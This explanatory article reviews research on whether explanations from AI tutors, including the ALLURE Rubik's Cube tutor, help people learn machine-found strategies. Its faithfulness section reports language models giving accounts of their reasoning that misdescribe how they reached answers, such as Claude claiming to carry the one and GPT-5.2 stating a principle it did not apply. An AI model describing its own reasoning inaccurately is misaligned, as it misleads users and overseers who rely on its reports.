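# Do explanations from AI tutors help people learn machine-generated strategies?

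## What a machine-generated strategy is and how learning from one is measured

A machine-generated strategy is a way of choosing actions that a computer found by search or learning, rather than one a person gave it. Computers have found such strategies for puzzles, board games and tracing faults in electrical circuits. Researchers have built tutoring programs to teach these strategies to people, including one that teaches the Rubik's Cube through animation and chat. Besides showing the right action, a tutor can add an explanation, which is any words or pictures meant to make clear why the strategy picks that action. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations make people better at the task, and the answer depends heavily on what the experimenter measures.

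### Strategies and the reasons behind them

In one simple game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With ten counters left, the right move is to take two, but that answer doesn't help a player facing eleven. A strategy covers every position a player may meet. A short one for this game is to always leave a multiple of four. It works because, whatever the opponent takes, the player can then take enough to make the two moves total four. The pile falls from eight to four to zero, and the player takes the last counter.

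A program can play this game perfectly without containing that rule. It could instead use a table of moves (five counters, take one; six counters, take two) that it filled in by playing thousands of games and keeping the moves that won. The table and the rule give the same moves, but only the rule helps a person facing a pile bigger than any in the table.

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, built such a table out of matchboxes. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, described how it learned noughts and crosses. It had one box for each of the 287 essentially different positions that the opening player can meet, and the colours of the beads inside stood for the available squares. The operator shook the box for the current position, and the first bead to roll to the front determined the move. After a defeat, the operator removed the chosen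 bead from every box used in that game. After a draw, the operator added one extra bead of the chosen colour to each of those boxes, and after a win, three. Good moves gradually replaced bad ones. The device stored everything it had learned as counts of beads, so nobody could open a box and find the idea of a double threat, which any decent human player could name.

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues used inductive logic programming to get a strategy for the same game. This form of machine learning produces logical rules that people can read and put into words. One of the rules their program found, for positions winnable in two moves, describes the double threat. It translates roughly as "move so that you have two pairs and your opponent has none", where a pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. Large language models,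 the programs behind modern chatbots, are closer to the matchboxes. Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its Claude models learn their own strategies during training and that these are inscrutable even to the developers.

### Forms of explanation, and whether they are true

For the counters game, a tutor could offer the written rule about multiples of four, or a worked example that goes through one game and gives the reason for each step. The same moves without the reasons would be a demonstration. A highlighted picture might circle the counters in groups of four, an animation might show one group vanish with each pair of turns, and a chat would let the learner ask why taking three is a mistake. Studies often combine these. In their 2020 experiments, Ai and colleagues put written text beside pictures of the board, with green marking what made a move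 correct and red marking the line of play that followed from a wrong one.

An explanation in any of these forms may or may not describe what the machine computes. One that does is usually called *faithful*. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive account can miss the steps that produced the output. Anthropic's researchers found an example in Claude. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path inside the model estimates the sum while another computes the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it reached the answer, Claude describes carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text people had written, but had to develop its method of doing arithmetic separately.

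An unfaithful explanation, one that misdescribes how the machine reached its answer, can still teach a good method. A child could learn to add from an explanation about carrying the one, even if the machine added some other way. But the method will tend to be one people already knew, which defeats the purpose for someone who wants to learn what the machine found. The learner can't tell from the text alone that the explanation is unfaithful.

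Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tried to find out how common the problem is. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do on a similar question. They tested 18 language models, using five language models rather than people as observers, some of them also among the 18. Explanations improved the observers' predictions for all 18 models, by between 11 and 37 per cent of the possible improvement. But about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were bad enough that all five observers predicted wrongly. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight on, giving as its principle that it should take no active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

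### Five outcomes that come apart

When someone reports that an explanation "worked", they may mean that people liked it, could predict the machine's next action, performed well with the machine's help, performed well alone, or applied the strategy to something new. Researchers in this field use "comprehension" to mean how well a learner, working alone, applies the strategy to unseen problems of the kind studied. Transfer is the use of a learned strategy on problems of a different kind or appearance.

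Two people learning the counters game might have identical scores on liking, prediction and assisted play, yet differ in what they have learned. Suppose one has watched an animated tutor play with piles of up to twelve. She finds the animation clear and gives it top marks. She correctly predicts that the program will take two from a pile of ten, because she remembers seeing it, and she wins every game with hints on the screen. When the hints stop and the pile is 23, she guesses. Her friend, who has picked up the rule about multiples of four, takes three and wins. But he goes wrong when the players agree to allow takes of up to four. From a pile of 13 he takes one to leave twelve, and an opponent who knows better takes two to leave ten. He didn't switch to multiples of five because he hadn't seen that four mattered only as one more than the largest permitted take.

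Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, observed splits of this sort in real people. Their participants looked at photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI system, right three times out of four, backed its verdicts either with four photographs of similar plates or with a list of the ingredients it had recognised. One set of 183 people had only to predict the AI's verdict. They scored 64 per cent with both kinds of explanation, and most preferred the photographs. A separate set of 102 people made the judgement themselves:

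| What participants saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No AI | 46% |
| AI verdict only | 68% |
| AI verdict with an explanation | 74% |
| Photographs, when the AI was wrong | 63% |
| Ingredient list, when the AI was wrong | 48% |

Of the people who saw explanations in this second experiment, 63 per cent preferred the ingredient lists, and on average they trusted the AI more when it gave them. People therefore accepted more of the AI's errors with the more popular explanation. Which explanation they preferred depended on whether they were predicting or deciding. The two comparison groups were small, at 18 and 19 people, though the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Nobody had to judge a meal after the AI was removed, so the 74 per cent measures performance with the AI's help and doesn't show whether people learned anything.

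Higher trust together with more missed errors looks like over-trust, which is more confidence in an AI system, or in one's own understanding of it, than the evidence warrants. In the position paper *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) warn that a simplified explanation may make people feel they understand without actually learning. To distinguish feeling from learning, researchers need to compare questionnaire answers with test results.

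Tests of transfer need more planning, because the new problems must look different but still be solvable with the same strategy. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, taught people to find a faulty gate in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that splits the suspects most evenly. The researchers then set problems about circuits, a clog in a system of water pipes, and finding a number in an ordered list. Halving the possibilities is the right strategy for all of them. They gave partial credit based on how much information the chosen test would provide, so a nearly even split earned nearly full marks.

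### The explanatory effect

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts how Michie proposed a ranking of machine learning systems twenty-five years after the matchbox paper. A weak learner improves its own predictions. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches people what it has learned, and their own performance measurably improves. By this standard, an explanation is good if people can use it correctly, regardless of how elegant it looks.

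Ai and colleagues turned the standard into a subtraction in 2020:

**explanatory effect = comprehension after explanations − comprehension in the self-learning group**

The self-learning group practises on the same problems without explanations. Both terms are average scores on new problems, which learners solve without help after a brief period of study. A positive result means the explanation helped, and a negative one means it did harm. In their 2025 restatement, Ai and colleagues specify that the two averages come from separate, randomly drawn groups and that a suitable statistical test must support a positive result.

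Suppose 40 people learn the counters game, 20 with explanations and 20 without (the self-learning group). Before training, both groups choose the right move 45 per cent of the time. Afterwards, the explanation group scores 74 per cent and the self-learning group 61 per cent. The explanatory effect is 74 − 61, or 13 percentage points. A study without a self-learning group would have reported a gain of 29 points, including 16 that came from practice.

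Comparing two groups isolates the effect of explanations only if the groups differ in nothing else. In the 2020 experiments, both groups were told after every practice move which of two candidate moves was correct, but only one group saw the reasons. If the self-learning group had not been told the answers, the difference between the groups would have combined the effect of seeing reasons with the effect of being told the correct move. In the 2025 trial, the explanation groups also saw highlights on the feedback pictures, so the measured effect is that of text and highlights together. The groups also need to be large enough. One student sample in the 2020 work ended up with seven people who had explanations and two who didn't, which is far too few to support a conclusion.

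A ceiling effect arises when people already score so well that they have little room to improve. If self-learners reach 95 per cent, an explanation can add at most five points. Ai and colleagues first tried ordinary noughts and crosses on London undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers, and saw no consistent effect. They attributed this to the adults' experience of the game and thought the children had too much to take in. So they disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which the nine squares become nine territories on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The disguise helps only if people who know noughts and crosses fail to recognise it and so do not transfer what they know. The researchers also restricted the main analysis to people with middling starting scores (58 out of 90 in the online sample).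 This removes players near the ceiling, but it also means the result applies to fewer kinds of learner.

Another remedy is to divide the gain by the largest gain possible, as Mayne and colleagues do with their predictions. In the invented example, the self-learners fell 39 points short of a perfect score, so a gain of 13 is a third of what was possible. This correction can exaggerate small gains near the top of the scale. A rise from 95 to 98 per cent counts as 60 per cent of the possible gain, though chance could easily produce a three-point difference.

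### Cognitive load and self-explanation

Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on working memory, which holds the few things a person is thinking about at the moment. Even a short rule can demand a lot. Nim is like the counters game, but with several piles and no limit on how many counters a player takes from one pile. The winning rule is to split each pile into powers of two, cancel equal pairs, and move so that nothing remains uncancelled. Piles of three, four and five become 2+1, 4 and 4+1. The fours cancel and the ones cancel, which leaves a two, so the player should take two from the pile of three. Many people would want paper to work this out. A well-chosen concept can reduce the load. In noughts and crosses, for example, counting pairs on the board is easier than imagining every reply. Ai and colleagues proposed a "cognitive window", the range in which a machine's rule is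 simple enough to learn and saves the learner mental work. Cognitive load may also affect whether people engage with an explanation at all. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that their participants found the ingredient lists tiring to check and went along with the AI to avoid the effort.

In self-explanation, learners state the reasons themselves. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty point to earlier research in which producing an explanation taught people more than receiving one. This complicates the subtraction, because people in a self-learning group also come up with explanations. Someone who practises the counters game for long enough may well discover the multiples of four, so an explanatory effect of zero can mean either that the tutor's reasons were useless or that the learners found equally good ones. Asking people for their reasons can also change what they do. When Buçinca and colleagues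 had 11 people think aloud while judging the meals, eight preferred the photographs, like the people who had only predicted the AI's verdicts. The researchers suspect that talking made the 11 think harder. In the Island Game, Ai and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for written reasons only after the final test. For positions three moves from a win, no participant's description met the researchers' standard for high quality, although roughly half to three quarters of the moves being described were correct, depending on the group.

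## A Rubik's Cube tutor that explains by animation and chat

ALLURE is a tutoring program from the University of South Carolina that teaches people the opening stage of a Rubik's Cube solution. A computer works out the moves, and students learn them from an animated cube and a chatbot. Lakkaraju, Hassan and colleagues (2022) described it in *ALLURE* as the first tool, to their knowledge, that both learns to solve the cube and explains its solutions to people. The solver's strategy goes through several stages of selection and translation before it reaches the student, and these stages determine how much of it the student sees.

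A Rubik's Cube has about 43 billion billion arrangements. ALLURE teaches learners to make the white cross, in which the four edge pieces around the white centre are in place and the second colour of each matches the neighbouring centre. Many beginners' methods start with this step, so the goal is a human idea, but a machine generated the way of reaching it.

### The solver

The moves come from DeepCubeA, a program that Agostinelli, McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues (2019) described in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*. Its core is a neural network that estimates how many turns a cube is from being solved. Nobody gave it example solutions. For training, a computer took the solved cube and scrambled it with between one and 30 random turns. The program then tried all 12 possible quarter turns on each scrambled cube and revised its estimate:

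**new estimate = 1 + lowest current estimate among the 12 resulting cubes**

The solved cube always counts as zero, so a cube one turn away soon gets an estimate of one. Cubes two turns away can then get the right estimate from those, and so on. The network trained on ten billion cubes in 36 hours.

DeepCubeA solves a cube by searching through possible sequences of turns. It scores each position by adding the estimated number of turns remaining to 0.6 times the number already made, and it explores further from the positions with the lowest scores. It solved all 1,000 test cubes and found the shortest possible solution for 60.3 per cent of them. Most of the other solutions were two turns longer than the shortest.

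A list of twenty-odd turns solves only one scramble. Agostinelli (2021), in *How explainable artificial intelligence can help humans innovate*, admitted that a person would be "hard-pressed" to learn the cube from the website that displays DeepCubeA's solutions, and proposed breaking the solution into a few general steps, as human guides do. Steps that are easy to remember take more turns. Vancore, Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Student Engagement in AI-Assisted Complex Problem Solving*, reprint a comparison in which a beginner's method needs 216 turns to solve a scramble that can be solved in 19.

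### From move sequences to rules

ALLURE represents each step as a subgoal, which is a partly specified cube. Stickers that don't matter are grey. In the white cross subgoal, only the cross and the centres need colours, so one picture stands for every cube with a finished cross.

As Vancore and colleagues describe it, the program works backwards from the goal. DeepCubeA finds sequences of turns that lead to the white cross from many cubes. The program groups cubes by the sequences they need, treating symmetrical cubes as alike. It takes the group closest to the goal and uses inductive logic programming to find a logical condition that fits the cubes in the group (the positive examples) and excludes other cubes (the negative examples). That condition becomes a new subgoal, and the sequence of turns links it to the goal. The program repeats this until the subgoals cover every cube. A person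 could then start anywhere on the resulting graph by checking which condition the cube meets and making the turns on the link.

Lakkaraju, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *Trust and ethical considerations in a multi-modal, explainable AI-driven chatbot tutoring system*, describe a version with more human guidance. They use DeepCubeA to search for sequences that put one piece in place without disturbing pieces already placed. To keep the set small enough to memorise, the program prioritises short sequences and adds a new one only when the existing ones leave some cubes unsolved. ALLURE therefore teaches a strategy that its designers have shaped for learners. The rules are faithful to that strategy, but they come from DeepCubeA's solutions and don't explain how the network estimates distance.

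Agostinelli, Panta and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Pathfinding for Inscrutable Planners with Inductive Logic Programming*, tried the graph method on a much smaller puzzle, the three-disk Towers of Hanoi, which has only 27 arrangements. Their program learned a graph of 15 subgoals, which they reduced to 12 and then to three rules about the largest disk. Making a strategy for the whole Rubik's Cube that easy to remember is far harder, and the 2022 and 2024 ALLURE papers both illustrate the approach with the same single rule for the white cross.

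The rule applies when an edge piece of the cross is in the bottom layer, below its proper place, with its white sticker facing sideways. In the example, the piece is white and orange. Its white sticker is on the orange side of the cube and its orange sticker is underneath, on the yellow side. The rule prescribes four quarter turns, written D′, F′, R, F. The letters stand for the down, front and right faces, and the mark means anticlockwise. With the white centre on top and the orange centre on the right, the turns work like this:

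- D′ brings the piece round to the front of the bottom layer.
- F′ lifts it to the edge between the front and right faces, but knocks the front piece of the cross out of place.
- R swings the white-orange piece up into the cross.
- F undoes F′ and puts the front piece back.

The last three turns follow a pattern that experienced solvers know well, in which the third turn undoes the first. People use it to move one piece while leaving others where they were. Nobody taught DeepCubeA this pattern, but Agostinelli and colleagues found it in 13 per cent of all runs of three turns in DeepCubeA's solutions, compared with 9 per cent for a conventional program that always finds the shortest solution.

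### What the student sees

The ALLURE screen has a virtual cube in the middle, which the student can turn or reset, with a mirror that shows the hidden faces. A tutorial and nine short practice scenarios are on the left, and the student can play the scenarios' animations forwards or backwards. A chatbot called ALLY is on the right. The text comes from templates that turn each logical condition into an English sentence. The animations only show the moves, so any explanation has to come from the text.

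Lakkaraju and colleagues give a sample conversation about the white cross in their 2024 paper. The chatbot says that the white-orange piece is out of place and names the centres next to its two stickers. It then gives three turns that align the piece and a fourth that completes the cross. The student learns when to use the sequence and what it achieves, but not why the fourth turn is there. A student who knew that this turn repairs the damage from F′ could skip it whenever the front of the cross was still unfinished. Vancore and colleagues suggest that future versions should justify the moves they recommend.

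The sample conversation has another weakness. When the student complains, "I did not understand a thing, you idiot", the chatbot warns the student about language and, after an apology, moves on to the turns without clarifying its first message. The researchers wrote the exchange to illustrate their filter for abusive language, but a good tutor would have dealt with the confusion too.

Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) User Interface Design for Solving a Rubik's Cube*, report that the process was neither transparent nor accessible when they showed the program's internal logic on the screen. The team responded with chat explanations and an animated cube. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Driven User Interface Design for Solving a Rubik's Cube*, tested the platform with ten users and drew lessons for its design. A usability test like this can find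 confusing screens and controls, but ten people are too few to show whether explanations improve learning.

### The 2025 pilot

Vancore and colleagues then ran a pilot with 31 students at a university in the south-eastern United States. Sessions lasted 30 minutes to two hours. The researchers encouraged students to start with at least one practice scenario, in which animation and chat guided them through a few turns, but let confident students skip it. Students then attempted two challenge tasks, making the white cross from a simple scramble and from a harder one. During these tasks, they could look through solutions that DeepCubeA had generated. They also took a mental rotation test before and after using ALLURE, which required them to pick out drawings of the same three-dimensional object from a different angle.

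Students made an average of about 120 cube moves each, but 87 per cent of these moves were made while playing with the virtual cube outside the AI-guided tasks. Practice accounted for 2 per cent and the challenges for 11 per cent. These figures may understate how much explanation the students saw, because they could watch an animation without making a move.

To look for patterns of use, the researchers applied k-means clustering, a method that puts people with similar figures into the same group. They fed it eight measures, including tasks completed, cube resets and the share of moves made in practice. None of the eight counted animations played or messages sent to the chatbot. The method produced three groups, which the researchers named Challengers, Explorers and Emerging Strategists. They published the group averages as standard scores, which convert to roughly these figures:

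| | Challengers | Explorers | Emerging Strategists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (implied by the averages) | 6 | 8 | 17 |
| Practice scenarios completed | 1.5 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Challenge tasks completed | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Cube moves | 163 | 108 | 110 |
| Moves outside any task | 52% | 87% | 99% |
| Normalised gain in mental rotation | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.10 |

Normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that a student made. For students whose scores fell, the researchers divided the loss by the starting score instead.

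The result is awkward for a tutor built around guided explanation, because the Explorers did the most guided practice and, on average, gained nothing in spatial reasoning. The Challengers focused on the challenge tasks and gained the most. Vancore and colleagues say the Challengers tended to avoid practice, but the Challengers completed about as many scenarios as the average student. The Emerging Strategists did skip practice, along with nearly everything else.

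Vancore and colleagues suggest that the Challengers improved their spatial reasoning by spending time on hard, AI-guided puzzles. That may be right, but the students chose how to use ALLURE. A student who picks up spatial puzzles quickly might go straight to the challenges because they look more fun, then do better on the second rotation test because she has now seen how such tests work. Her record would look the same as that of a student who had learned from the challenges. A student who finds the cube baffling might do four practice scenarios for that reason, and his flat score would then look like a failure of the practice. In one analysis, the researchers adjusted for scores on the first rotation test, which makes the students more comparable at the start but can't remove differences in how fast they learn or how hard they try. To find out whether practice or challenge tasks cause a gain,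 the researchers would have to assign students to them at random.

The estimates are also fragile. After allowing for first-test scores, Challengers probably did better than Explorers on the second test. The estimated difference in normalised gain is 0.51, but the paper's text and table disagree about the 95 per cent credible interval, the range that has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true difference under the statistical model. The text gives −0.04 to 0.9, which includes zero, while the table gives 0.04 to 0.96, which doesn't. The table's interval centres on 0.50, close to the estimate, so the error is probably in the text. The disagreement hardly matters, because there were only about six Challengers, and one or two students near the top of the scale, where small improvements count for a lot, could shift the group's average a long way.

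The pilot also produced a hint of overconfidence. Emerging Strategists rated their complex problem solving higher than Explorers rated theirs, yet finished almost none of the challenges. They also started very few, so there is little performance to compare with their confidence. Vancore and colleagues write that this group was more confident than the Challengers too, but their model gives that difference a probability of only 71 per cent, below the 85 per cent minimum they had set for calling a difference possible.

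### What the pilot left untested

The pilot provides neither of the two scores needed to calculate an explanatory effect. It had no comparison group that used the same cube without explanations. Average mental rotation scores rose from 58 to 63 per cent, but people often improve when they repeat a test. Vancore and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which playing with a Rubik's Cube improved mental rotation, so free play might have produced the same rise.

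The researchers also didn't measure whether students understood the strategy. They could have given students new scrambles after switching ALLURE off, or asked them which condition calls for D′, F′, R, F. Finishing a challenge task is weaker evidence, since students could copy DeepCubeA's solutions. Mental rotation is a different skill, so a student could learn the white cross perfectly and be no better at matching drawings. Because students received animation and chat together, the pilot can't show what either contributed.

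Some of the same researchers have since worked on making the search itself readable. In *Inductive Logic Programming for Heuristic Search*, Panta, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) had a computer learn logical rules that estimate the remaining distance to the solution of a puzzle with 181,440 arrangements. Their results concern how well the rules guide a computer, so they don't show whether people can learn from the rules.

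In their 2024 paper, Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a large study in high schools, in which the control group would learn the white cross on a real cube from web pages without a chatbot. The proposed measures included solving time and enjoyment. As of December 2026, the team does not appear to have published results from such a study. If the students using ALLURE did better, the reason would still be unclear, because the groups would differ in the chatbot, the animations and possibly the kind of cube. A cleaner comparison would give all the students the same virtual cube and animated turns, but show the explanations to only half of them.

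## Three views on whether explanations teach

Researchers would disagree about how that comparison would turn out. Some would expect the students with explanations to do better, because they wouldn't have to find the rule themselves. Others would expect little difference, since both groups would see the same turns and get the same practice. Still others would worry that with a tutor always ready to explain, students would have less to work out and would think they understood when they didn't. Researchers who study ordinary teaching have had the same argument for decades.

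### Explanations carry the strategy

People who take this view use Michie's criterion for ultra-strong machine learning. The criterion, as described in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), requires a person taught by the machine to do better than someone who has studied only the training data. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), most modern machine learning is only weak by Michie's ranking, including AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players.

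Writers who use the criterion differ over whose performance should rise. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) refers to "joint performance", which could include a person who still relies on the machine. Muggleton and colleagues require the person's own performance to rise, and only their version tests learning. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* also holds that an explanation has to be useful to its user to count as one. That definition excludes explanations that fail, so researchers testing whether explanations work have to count everything a tutor offers as an explanation, including the failures.

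Michie wanted machines to add to people's knowledge as well as to the supply of software, as Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) recount in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*. But *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) credits him with pointing out, in 1982, that people and machines may represent the same knowledge in ways that don't match. Michie's "human window" is the range of representations that people can follow. Hardly anyone could memorise a table of ten thousand positions, so such a table lies outside the window.

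The case for explaining begins with how hard it is to find a rule from examples. In their 2020 work, Ai and colleagues treat the learner as someone searching through possible rules with limited capacity. Suppose a strategy consists of n rules. Each rule follows one of m templates and has at most j conditions, and the learner has p concepts to put into the slots. The formula they use for the number of possible strategies is:

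**mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ**

Their program for noughts and crosses began with four templates and three concepts. With two conditions per rule, that gives 108 strategies of one rule, 11,664 of two rules and about 1.26 million of three. People try the more likely rules first, so they don't have to consider every strategy, but a few dozen practice positions may still be far too few for a learner to find the right one.

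The machine has already done this search. If its rule falls inside the human window, a learner can read it in a minute or two, and using a rule is often much easier than finding it. So a learner who reads the rule should do better than one who has only the examples. Muggleton and colleagues think there is a class of rules that are hard to discover but easy to apply. They found one that almost none of their students could work out but most could use after reading it.

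The weak step in this argument is the assumption that someone who has read a rule can use it. A person can read the powers-of-two rule for Nim, agree with every word and still be unable to play by it.

Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty also want explanations to teach, but they treat reading an AI system's explanation as a learning activity. Designers should therefore first ask what the person already knows and needs to learn. On this approach, a tutor may not have to describe the algorithm at all. People might learn more from being told where the system fails or from trying different inputs. The approach offers only uncertain support for teaching people the machine's own rule.

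### Examples and practice do the teaching

*Student Learning* (Lee and Anderson, 2013), a review of research on instruction, opens with a remark by Herbert Simon, a founder of cognitive science, that learning comes only from what the student does and thinks, and that a teacher can help only by influencing those things. People who favor practice add that students often read an explanation and then carry on thinking and acting as before.

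There is research behind this complaint. Roelle, Müller and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Instructional Explanations*, cite a review by Jörg Wittwer and Alexander Renkl, who concluded in 2008 that instructional explanations often have minimal effects. Wittwer and Renkl put this down partly to explanations that have no connection with what learners are working on at the time. Roelle and colleagues also use a ranking by the psychologist Michelene Chi, which makes "what the student does" more precise:

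- *Active* learners engage with the material without adding to it. In the counters game, they might copy out "leave a multiple of four".
- *Constructive* learners produce something the material didn't contain, such as the right move from a pile of 23.
- *Interactive* learners also get feedback on what they produced and respond to it.

Chi predicts that constructive learners will learn more than active ones, and that interactive learners will learn the most. By that prediction, a complete explanation is at a disadvantage because it leaves the reader little to do except repeat it. Beginners also struggle to pick out the central principle in an explanation (Hefter et al., 2023). Someone new to the cube who reads about a misplaced piece, two centres and four turns may not know which of those facts determines the moves.

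Examples and practice avoid some of these problems. Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000) define a worked example in *Learning from Examples* as an expert's solution for the learner to study. A learner can compare several examples and look for what they have in common. Practice also helps because, as Lee and Anderson report, people tend to remember what they generate and can learn from their own mistakes. Some skills may also be hard to put into words. Ai and colleagues, who build systems that explain, accept that people acquire implicit knowledge only by practising.

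Explanations may hinder learning as well as fail to help it. Lee and Anderson describe preschool children who explored a toy less after an adult showed them one thing it could do than children whose demonstration was interrupted. A stated rule could narrow an adult's attention in the same way. The player who knew to leave multiples of four kept doing so after the players agreed to allow takes of up to four.

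People on this side disagree about how much of the solution to show learners. Lee and Anderson count worked examples as direct instruction because they show the solution, whereas advocates of discovery learning want students to find it. Pure discovery has had severe critics since the 1960s, and students who flounder for long enough may not remember how they eventually solved the problem. In work that Lee and Anderson review, students who had to discover how to solve algebra-like problems did better than instructed students after long practice, but worse when they had only a quarter as many problems. The most defensible claim is therefore that verbal explanations add little for people who have good examples and enough time, which a study with ten minutes of practice doesn't test.

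### Ready help replaces reasoning

The objection to on-demand help is strongest when the tutor is good. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and a co-author ran a 12-week chess course in which some students could ask for AI help whenever they wanted. These students improved less than half as much as those who received only automatic tips. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, the co-author's account, attributes this to the loss of productive struggle, or effort on problems that are hard for the learner but within reach.

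On this view, people learn most from problems slightly beyond what they can do comfortably. If help is one click away, they will use it on some of those problems and miss the work that would have taught them something. Asking for help does little harm when a problem is hopeless, or so easy that there was little to learn. Because learners perform well with help, the damage stays hidden until the help stops. Lee and Anderson describe a related idea, "desirable difficulty", in which conditions that slow people down during training often improve what they remember and how well they transfer it.

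A separate worry is that help makes people overestimate their understanding. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil coined the term *illusion of explanatory depth* for people's tendency to think they know how something works in more detail than they do. Their participants rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, tried to write out how the devices worked, and then lowered their ratings. People can easily mistake familiarity with a device's visible parts for knowledge of how it works. A tutor could cause the same mistake, because a student who follows every sentence of an explanation may assume she could have written it. Kenneth Koedinger, who studies how people learn, says that people have illusions about their own and others' learning because nobody can see learning directly.

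The loss of practice and the illusion of understanding can occur separately. The chess students knew they were relying too much on the AI but asked for help more and more often anyway, which held back their progress. They may still have misjudged how well they played. Another student could practise diligently and still overestimate what she knows.

Applying the argument from chess to explanations also requires assuming that a reason replaces students' thinking as much as a solution does, which may not be true. Students who ask for a solution no longer have to find it, but someone who hears that F puts the front piece of the cross back still has to work out when to leave that turn out. The chess study can't show whether people do this further work or accept the reason as they would accept a move, because it varied when students could get help, not whether the help included reasons.

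### What supporters of each view can accept

All of these views are compatible with Simon's remark. Someone who favours explaining can say that a good rule changes what students think about while they practise. Ai and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, according to several studies, explanations shouldn't be presented alone, because people don't always benefit from them without a specific problem to work on. Someone who favours letting students struggle first can accept an explanation that comes afterwards. *Are instructional explanations more effective in the context of an impasse?* (2008) reports that readers learned more from the same explanation if the researchers first made them notice a conflict between the text and their own ideas. Roelle and colleagues got better results from explanations with gaps that learners had to fill in than from complete ones.

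Feedback may be another point of agreement. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. Explanations were associated with better joint performance mainly when people also found out the correct answer after each case. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so some other difference between them may explain the pattern. The results also concern joint performance, not what people could do alone afterwards.

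A tutor could combine all this by setting a problem, waiting until the learner got stuck, stating the rule and then saying nothing during the next ten problems. How long to wait is a hard question. Lee and Anderson use the term "assistance dilemma" for the choice between giving help, which prevents floundering, and withholding it, which leaves the learner more to do. The best choice probably varies, since more experienced learners tend to benefit from less guidance. Koedinger, Rau and McLaughlin (2023) also argue that many debates about teaching methods disappear once people notice that they have different learning goals in mind. For instance, learning to turn a cube quickly takes repetition, but a learner may need an explanation to understand why the fourth turn is there.

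### Where they part

Some disagreements remain after these compromises because the three views lead to different predictions about the same experiment. The table lists results that would count against each view. A finding of no difference counts only if the study was large enough to detect a difference and the learners had room to improve.

| Question | Against "explanations carry the strategy" | Against "practice does the teaching" | Against "ready help replaces reasoning" |
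|---|---|---|---|
| Does a stated rule beat examples? | Learners who read the rule do no better on new problems than learners who spend the same time on more examples | Learners who read the rule do better, even after both groups have practised a lot | Learners who can reread the rule whenever they like do better than those who must find it |
| Do automatically written explanations work? | Short, accurate text from a language model adds nothing to practice | The text raises unaided scores above those from practice alone | Learners who can request the text at any time do well alone and judge their own understanding correctly |
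| Are words needed? | People who watch silent demonstrations do as well as people who also read the reasons | People who watch can copy the moves but fail on new problems until someone states the reason | People who can replay demonstrations at will learn as much as people who must attempt each move first |
| Should the answer accompany the reason? | Adding a reason to the answer makes no difference to later scores | Adding a reason to the answer raises later scores | Learners who get both at once do as well later as learners who must first try alone |
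| Does the format matter? | The same rule teaches well in one format and badly in another | Text teaches more than an animation of the same solution | The format that people find clearest also gives the best unaided scores |
| What survives without the tutor? | The benefit of explanations disappears within weeks | The benefit lasts and extends to problems of a different kind | Learners who had help on demand do as well as the others after losing it |

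Some of these results would weaken the case for explanations more than others. If automatically written explanations fail, people who believe in explaining can argue that a human expert might have explained the same rule better. The failure would still matter in practice. Earlier systems for teaching machine-generated strategies relied on templates that experts wrote by hand, and Ai and colleagues turned to language models in 2025 because experts had to repeat that work for every new subject. A finding that demonstrations without explanations teach just as well would be harder to dismiss, because it would mean that learners can work out the rule from the moves, and explanations are supposed to spare them that search.

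## When a stated rule helps and when it hurts

In December 2016, Muggleton and colleagues ran the first experiment built around Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which took about 20 minutes of a university class. They gave 43 cognitive science students in Osnabrück a problem in made-up chemistry, with observations about invented substances and test results that marked some pairs of substances as exothermic and others as not. The students had to work out what made a pair exothermic. The answer had the same structure as grandparenthood. If the substances had been people, and the observations had listed everyone's father and mother, the exothermic pairs would have been grandparents and their grandchildren. Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, had already solved the problem and produced four short rules, one for each type of grandparent.

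Twenty-two students, chosen at random, tried to find the rule themselves. They answered seven test questions, read Metagol's rules and then answered seven similar questions. The other 21 did an unrelated task and went straight to the rules. Of the 22, 13 wrote down a rule and only one got it right. That student had full marks on both tests, and Muggleton and colleagues left the scores out of the averages:

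| | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Students with examples only | 1.76 |
| The same students after reading the rules | 5.24 |
| Students who went straight to the rules | 4.33 |
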